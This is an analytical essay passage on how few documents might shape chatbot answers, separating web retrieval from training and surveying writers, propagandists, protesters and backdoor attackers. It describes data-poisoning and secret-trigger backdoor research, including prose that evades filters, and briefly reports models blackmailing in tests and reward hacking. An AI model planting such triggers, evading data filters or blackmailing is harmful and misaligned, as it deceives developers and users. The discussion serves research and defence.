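The two studies are much closer on how often chatbots linked to the network than on how often they repeated its claims. This suggests that the dispute is mostly about what chatbots do with such pages once they find them. That depends on the question, since chatbots are more likely to repeat a falsehood when the prompt assumes it is true. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning, which Alyukov and colleagues criticize. That probably explains little of the gap, because only 29 of the 181 answers that repeated a claim in an earlier NewsGuard audit carried a disclaimer.

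Timing may have mattered too. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, but six of them repeated the claim as fact. About seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots whether he had banned it, and their appendix on references to Pravda domains records none in the answers. By then the chatbots could have found articles debunking the story. In an informal test published in November by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot called this claim and another from NewsGuard's audit false and linked to fact-checkers.

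Alyukov and colleagues think data voids better explain the links. These are topics that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search returns whatever exists. All 34 links in their study appeared in answers to narrow questions, with 20 in the 160 responses about obscure details and 14 in the 160 responses to NewsGuard's prompts. The 96 responses about widely debunked claims had none. They argue that if grooming had worked, links would have appeared in all three groups.

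This is good evidence about search, but weaker evidence about training. A model that had learned a claim could repeat it without linking to anything. Only 4 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim linked to the network in support of it. Gemini gave about two thirds of the 21, while nearly all the links came from Copilot. The other 17 responses might have come from other websites, training or invention, and the study didn't test which. The researchers consider invention unlikely because different chatbots made the same errors, but shared training data could also produce that pattern.

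A deliberate campaign can also fill a data void. An article in Lawfare describes how a false story can do this once enough fringe sites repeat it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets voids, because it translates material in bulk whether or not the Western press covers the subject. But a network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day will become the main source on some obscure subjects without targeting them.

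The NewsGuard report describes the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data" and also warns about it saturating their training data. Its examples support the claim about retrieval much better. One chatbot cited an article from February 20, 2025, and NewsGuard published the audit on March 6. A model could hardly have learned the article through training in those two weeks.

Later work has continued to focus on links. FDD (2026), a March memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, examined whether foreign state-aligned media influence the sources that chatbots cite. It studied citations rather than bias because citations can be measured, while bias has no universal standard. But a study of citations will miss anything a model learned and repeats without citing a source.

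### Answers that changed within days

Some people have changed a chatbot's answer with a single web page. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain described publishing an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a contest that doesn't exist. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) repeated the ranking within 24 hours, and ChatGPT repeated it too. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, at least at first.

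In *The AI Slop Loop*, Lily Ray describes testing the same weakness alongside Germain. In January 2026 she posted an article on her blog about a Google search update that had never happened, to see whether AI Overviews would report it as fact, and the results alarmed her.

Google's AI Overviews included the false claim that the novelist Chuck Wendig had a cat. PC Gamer reported that the summary cited a blog post in which Wendig had joked about a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath. Wilkowski (2026) writes in *AI poisoning* that in February the summaries still described a cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese.

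The speed of cases like the hot-dog ranking is strong evidence of retrieval, because a search engine can index a new page within hours, while a page used in training takes months to affect a released model. Wendig's case took longer, but the summary cited the page it had used.

Answers can also change back quickly. When Gizmodo repeated the hot-dog question, Google's summary no longer mentioned Germain and said that no prominent technology journalist was known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first made up a list of other journalists, then, after more questions, called Germain's title fake and linked to his page. Such changes don't require retraining the model. The company may have changed its system, or the search may have found the new articles about the prank. Gizmodo attributed the episode to companies scraping the web and feeding it into the model without vetting, which confuses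 retrieval with training.

A long delay between a document's publication and a chatbot's repeating its claims, however, doesn't show that the model learned them in training. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents fake 'Kyloren syndrome' as real medical condition* describes a search summary that included a disease a neuroscience writer had invented as a joke seven years earlier. The hoax had plenty of time to enter training data, but it was also still available to search.

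### Telling learning from retrieval

The most direct test is to ask the same question with web access turned off. Researchers can query a commercial model through its programming interface without a search tool, or run an open model offline. If the claim disappears, it came from the search. If it remains, the model either learned it or guessed, so the question shouldn't contain the answer. "Why did he ban it?" is a bad test because a model can accept the premise that he banned it without having learned anything about the story.

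| Test | If the system retrieved the claim | If the model learned it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off web access | The claim disappears | The claim remains | Guessing, or a leading question |
| Delete or alter the page | The answer changes once the search index updates | The answer stays the same | Copies on other sites |
| Compare models trained before and after publication, without search | Neither repeats it | Only the later model repeats it | Older pages that made the same claim |
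| Give half of a distinctive passage, without search | The model can't finish it | The model may finish it | Predictable wording |

A model's failure to complete a phrase is weak evidence that it did not train on the text, because models memorize only a small part of their training data. A successful completion is much stronger evidence that it did, provided the researchers include a comparison like the ordinary phrases that Waight and colleagues used.

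None of the cases above compared published facts with unpublished ones, but a writer who wants to know whether their own pages reached a model could plan such a comparison before publishing. They could invent 40 facts, each with a number from 1 to 1,000 as its answer, publish a random 20 and keep the rest private. When a newer model comes out, they would ask it all 40 questions without web access. A model that was equally likely to guess any number would get at least one of the published 20 right about 2% of the time, and two or more only about 0.02% of the time. Models favor some numbers over others, so the writer needs the private 20 to measure how often the model guesses correctly.

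NewsGuard's audit does contain weak evidence that the chatbots learned the claims in training. Every chatbot repeated at least one claim, including two chatbots that don't cite sources. But a chatbot can search without showing its sources, and two thirds of the prompts either assumed that the claim was true or were meant to elicit it.

Even a positive result with web access turned off wouldn't tell us how many documents the model had needed. Germain knew he had published one page, but that page reached the chatbots through search. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the phrases GPT-4o completed for Waight and colleagues appeared in its training data, or which copies mattered. Their figure of 3.1 million is for CulturaX, and a commercial corpus could contain far more or far less of the same text. To find out how many documents a model needs, researchers have to vary the number in its training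 data.

A negative result is at least as hard to interpret. If a chatbot doesn't repeat a planted claim, its developer may have filtered out the pages, the pages may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to learn from them, or post-training may have taught it to answer differently. Researchers who train their own models can test them after each stage, but outsiders can test only the finished chatbot, which may retain something from pretraining without showing it in answers to ordinary questions.

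## Arguments about how much influence a few documents give a writer

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many pages it takes to change a commercial chatbot, but people have drawn practical conclusions. Some urge writers to publish for future models. Others worry that writing about dangerous AI will help produce it. Protesters hope to spoil training data, and security researchers warn that attacks get easier as models grow. All of them assume something about how much a few documents matter among trillions of tokens. Whether their assumptions are reasonable depends mostly on what the documents would have to teach the model.

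### Writers who want models to learn from them

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (2025), advises anyone who posts online to treat AI models as part of their audience. He expects more people to ask models for information, so persuading a model even slightly would increase a writer's influence. He also hopes that models will remember writers whom people forget, and conjectures that models may favor writers who treat them as important.

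The pseudonymous essayist Gwern goes further in *You Should Write More Online*, saying that people who don't write are erasing themselves from the future. He would pay to have his website included in training data. His argument also depends on the premise that text published now will shape later models because those models will train partly on what earlier ones wrote. None of the experiments on document counts tracked an effect from one generation of models to the next.

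Gwern reports that models can identify his anonymous comments, and that they sometimes adopt a "Gwern" persona when a conversation turns to the model itself. Janus traces this persona to Gwern's early writing about GPT-3, which he wrote when few other people were asking what it might be like to be a language model. These reports suggest that a model can learn a lot about one writer. But Gwern has published a great deal and other people discuss his work, so we can't tell from his case how few pages would have been enough.

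These facts are also about Gwern, which matters because a writer's name is a fairly rare phrase and most pages that contain it support the same associations. A model could learn what Cowen thinks about a subject without changing its own answers about that subject. It is therefore easier for a writer to be remembered by a model than to persuade it, since persuasion usually involves a contested claim.

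The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment totaled roughly 300,000 English words, which a long-running blog can easily exceed. However, all 250 taught the same association. Cowen advises writers who want to be remembered to write online about many different topics, which would give a model a fuller picture of the writer but only a few pages on each topic. The earlier study of how models acquire facts found that models never learn a fact they encounter too rarely, so one excellent essay may have no lasting effect unless other people repeat its point.

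In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, Gwern offers advice that he describes as speculation: keep pages easy to crawl, avoid politics and current news, and record things that nobody else has written down. His ideal is an account of building a fence, written in an African language with very little text online. This makes sense if opposing and competing pages reduce a document's influence, but Olmo 3's filters would discard the page because it isn't in English. Developers' filters may be most likely to remove pages in the subjects and languages where one page could matter most.

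He also warns that long quotations may cause a developer to delete a page as a duplicate, and Olmo 3's developers did cut long passages that recurred across pages. He recommends saying that a text is wrong before quoting it, so that the model doesn't learn the error first. This may not be enough, because when Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that its contents were false, belief in the more plausible claims hardly changed.

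### Doubts about persuasion

The blogger Scott Alexander is more skeptical. His Astral Codex Ten post *Writing For The AIs* responds to *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an American Scholar essay about people who write for AI. He thinks a good summary of evidence can help a model's users, but only until models can write equally good summaries themselves. He tests the case for persuasion by asking whether a good argument for atheism would make future models more likely to be atheists.

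He expects companies to train their models to be neutral about religion, whatever the web says. If they didn't, a model might average the opinions in its training data, and his essay would be "a drop in the ocean." Or it might reason through the question on its own, and a superintelligent model wouldn't need his essay. Writing for AI would make sense only in a "sweet spot" between these cases, and he doesn't see what theory of AI motivation would produce one.

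The 250-document result doesn't refute this, because it concerns an association that no other document contradicted. People have argued about God for thousands of years. If a model's answer depends on the share of relevant documents that support each side, one essay on atheism has almost no effect, even if the number of unrelated documents makes no difference.

But atheism is close to the hardest example Alexander could have chosen. If only a dozen pages discuss a question, a few more could make up a substantial share of the writing on it, and the developer probably won't have trained the model to give a particular answer. His sweet spot may therefore exist for obscure questions, although the model would then learn an answer because its training data contains little else on the subject, not because the argument is good.

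The evidence for his premise about post-training is mixed. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, clean post-training removed compliance with harmful requests but not a bias toward one side of a comparison. His prediction is more plausible for religion than for most subjects people write about, because companies have an obvious reason to address religion.

Other writers have narrower aims. Sean Goedecke, a blogger, wants his ideas in training data as early as possible so that models will share them with other people, but he agrees with Alexander that trying to shape a model's personality is pointless. *Don't write for LLMs, just record everything* rejects the hope of immortality, says public writing is unlikely to make future models more useful to its author, and proposes keeping private records instead. If the author later gives those records directly to a model, the number of documents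 in pretraining no longer matters.

Writers also have trouble telling whether their work had any effect. In *Should you be writing for the AIs?* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen was happy to report that a reader had asked Perplexity about Cowen's views. Perplexity searches the web, so it could have described them even if no model had trained on his work. Alexander says that GPT sometimes refers him to his own posts, which could also come from search. Invented facts can show whether a model learned from a writer's pages, but it is much harder to test whether an argument changed a model's opinion, because other people will have published similar arguments.

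### Writers who describe how AI will behave

Advocates' warnings about AI may become training data for the systems they warn about. Alex Turner, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), argues that training a powerful model to predict text about AI having bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt them. He wanted researchers to measure the effect and developers to act on it if it proved strong. Possible remedies are filtering the data and adding more positive examples. Hyperstition is a common name for the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about.

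Turner doesn't ask critics to stop writing. He said in a disclaimer that self-censorship would make too little difference among trillions of other tokens. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical."

The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about the future of AI, answers this objection to its own work in *Against misalignment as self-fulfilling*. It argues that post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. For instance, Claude behaves much more like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be than like a robot from science fiction. The group expects post-training to matter even more as developers spend a larger fraction of their computing power on it, though it admits it knows of no formal argument linking that fraction to a model's values.

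It also discounts the reward-hacking experiment by Hu and colleagues, because that experiment used the documents in concentrated training after pretraining, and even simple post-training removed most of their effect. This is a fair criticism of using the study to predict what web pages will do, but it applies less well to the later pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, whose effects partly survived post-training. That result supports Turner's mechanism, but the team added too much text for it to show that a few essays could trigger the mechanism.

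The AI Futures Project, like Alexander, calls one more text a drop in the ocean. This is probably right about AI in general, because the web already contains thousands of stories about both good and bad AI, but it is less convincing for documents about one particular model. The group mentions an expert who worries more about research that names a specific model, since a later model might identify with the named one. There may be few other pages about how that model behaves in a given situation, so almost nothing might contradict the research. One reader of Turner's essay cites as proof that this can happen Claude 4's documentation, which has a section on strange behavior inspired by an earlier Anthropic paper. That example concerns a developer's research on its own models, and it doesn't show how many copies or discussions of the paper were in the training data.

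The dispute continued in 2026, when Anthropic attributed blackmail by its models in tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* objects that the research cited for this was mainly about a remedy. Training a model on reasoning about ethical dilemmas had reduced misbehavior more than training on stories about admirable AI. A commenter replied that an influence from pretraining was plausible because the stories also helped, adding more of them increased the benefit, and the effect lasted through further training. The essay's author answered that the model could equally have learned blackmail from stories about people. The research can't settle this, because a remedy that works doesn't identify the original cause. It also doesn't show how many documents advocates would need.

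### Publishing examples of helpful AI

Stories about good AI might make models better if stories about bad AI can make them worse. Aaron Silverbook's *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* proposed producing such stories on a large scale, and $5,000 in funding covered part of the cost of generating about a billion tokens. His *Silicon Morality Plays* announced 5,000 machine-written novels, many of them based on classic plots. In one, Huckleberry Finn has an AI companion that stays helpful to the end.

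A second collection had 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, in which angelic beings always help humanity. Geodesic, a research group, trained a model on them and told it in a system prompt that it was one of these beings. *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook's report on the project, describes the results as mildly positive, but the stories seemed less effective than dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. Silverbook became more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to shape a model's character.

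Gwern had predicted something similar. He argues that models learn to keep the facts of a fictional world separate from everything else, which is why their travel advice never includes Harry Potter's Floo Network. He also thinks models can usually detect fake accounts of AI behavior written to manipulate them. The agent backdoor experiment is consistent with part of this, since prose that stated a rule worked better than sample conversations. But a web publisher would struggle to use Silverbook's more effective method, because deduplication removes repeated text.

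The experiment also differed greatly from publishing a few documents on the web. The stories contained about half a billion tokens, some 1,200 times as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. A publisher also can't control a commercial chatbot's system prompt. Silverbook relied on other people to train and test models, as most advocates would have to.

### Protesters who want to spoil training data

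TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes a growing online movement that wants to make AI systems less useful by putting false or corrupted material into their training data. Its members hope people will stop trusting unreliable models.

The 250-document result gives this plan little support. Those models wrote normally without the trigger, so ordinary users would not have noticed a difference. The protesters want models to get worse in general, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* found that this kind of damage depends on the share of the training data that is planted. Even if damage falls more slowly than that share, in proportion to the share raised to the power 0.6, 250 documents in a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens would do only about 1/650 as much damage as planted text making up 0.1% of the corpus.

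Protesters might need fewer documents to make a model give false answers to particular questions, but only if the questions were obscure. On familiar subjects, the model would also learn from all the accurate pages, and filters would probably remove the most obviously corrupted text. It would also be hard to attribute a model's mistakes to the protest, since models already make mistakes.

TechRadar warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. Some of that damage could occur without a model being trained on false pages, because people can read them and search tools can retrieve them as soon as they are online. Protesters can therefore be more confident of misleading readers than of making future models less reliable.

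### Propagandists and the cost of a constant count

Souly and colleagues argue that if the required number of documents is constant, inserting them becomes easier as training datasets grow. This could mean that attacks take less effort, or only that they don't take more. With a constant count, the effort falls only if a larger fraction of published pages gets into the dataset.

A developer that needs more text might use more crawls or loosen its filters, and either would raise the fraction of an attacker's published pages that enter the training data. If the developer repeats good pages more often, an attacker whose pages are among them also benefits. But if it adds machine-written text, the fraction may not change. The reduction in how many documents an attacker needs is clearest in comparison with the older assumption that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data.

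Most propaganda makes contested claims, so this advantage may not apply to it. If a larger crawl includes more opposing pages, a propagandist may need proportionally more documents, except on subjects that few people write about.

The evidence on political text doesn't show that a few hundred documents are enough to change what a model learns. Waight and colleagues used at least 6,400 scripted articles in concentrated training, and the smallest amount of planted comments had almost no effect after supervised fine-tuning. The dispute over Russia's Pravda network is mostly about retrieval, where the number of training documents isn't relevant.

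The table below compares these cases. It includes an attacker with a secret trigger because the figure of 250 applies to that case.

| Actor and aim | Is the target contested? | Where the closest count comes from | Does the effect outlast post-training? | Can the writer check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone writer who wants a model to know their work | Mostly not | No direct count; 250 documents for gibberish, in pretraining | Unknown for small numbers of pages | Partly, with invented facts and no web access |
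| Lone writer who wants to change a model's opinion | Usually | 2,000 to 10,000 documents, in fine-tuning | Unknown | Hardly, because others make similar arguments |
| Advocate who writes about AI behavior | Yes for AI in general, less so for one named model | No minimum known; pretraining and later training used large amounts of text | Partly after pretraining on many documents | Only with help from people who train models |
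| Protester who wants models to get worse | Yes, by most other text | No fixed count; general damage in pretraining depends on share | Not established | Hardly, because models make mistakes anyway |
| Propagandist who promotes a political claim | Usually, except on neglected subjects | 6,400 articles, in further training after pretraining | Yes after light fine-tuning; unknown for commercial training | Partly, but the cause is hard to establish |
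| Attacker with a secret trigger | No | 250 documents for gibberish, in pretraining | Yes for some behaviors, no for others | Yes, by testing the trigger on the finished model |

### Attackers and defenders

Researchers disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from learning that a backdoor may take so few documents. Anthropic calls data poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the planted documents first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the trained model and adapt its defenses. On this view, publishing the result helps defenders more, since they might otherwise have ignored an attack they thought impossible. Attackers still have to get their text into the corpus and make its effect survive post-training.

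*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* gives reasons to doubt that inspection will be enough. Its most effective documents were ordinary prose with no distinctive format for a filter to detect, and a developer who ran only standard capability tests would have found nothing wrong.

A constant count also makes filtering harder, because defenders who rely on filtering alone must catch nearly all planted documents. If 10,000 planted documents reach a filter, it must catch 99% of them to leave no more than 100, the largest number with which the attack failed in the gibberish experiment. If 100,000 reach it, it must catch 99.9%. If an attack instead needed a 0.1% share of the 260-billion-token corpus, or about 155,000 documents, it would fail even if all 100,000 got through.

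On the other hand, developers can reject many innocent pages without losing much. Filtering and deduplication for Olmo 3 removed about 96% of the crawled documents before the team chose its final mix. A detector that wrongly discarded another 1% would do little harm, provided those pages weren't unusually valuable. But the developer still needs some feature that distinguishes planted pages from others, and an attacker will try not to leave one.

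The advantage of moving second also lasts for only one model at a time. Attackers can study a published filter and write their next pages to get past it, although the researchers who planted comments found that repeated revision didn't significantly improve the comments' survival. Developers can apply new detectors to old crawls before training the next model.

Acting after the attacker helps a developer most when the developer already knows what behavior to look for. In small tests by Souly and colleagues, a modest number of opposing examples greatly weakened a known backdoor. If nobody suspects a trigger, the developer can still inspect the model but may not know what to test. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for familiar attacks than for new ones.

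### A low count is available to everyone

If a few hundred documents are enough to teach a model something, anyone who can get that many into its training data can influence it. The low number doesn't by itself favor advocates over their opponents, or propagandists over fact-checkers. It can help whoever writes first about a neglected subject, but only until someone else writes about it too.

Suppose that 12 pages in a corpus oppose a claim and none support it. A writer who adds 250 supporting pages raises the supporting share from zero to 95%. If an opponent then adds 250 opposing pages, the supporting share falls to 49%. Each side has added only 250 pages, but the question is now contested, and each further page has less effect than it would have had at the start.

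Secret triggers are different because opponents can't publish documents to counter an association they don't know about. Anyone can try to plant a trigger, but an attacker who succeeds keeps the advantage until a developer finds it or happens to train the behavior away.
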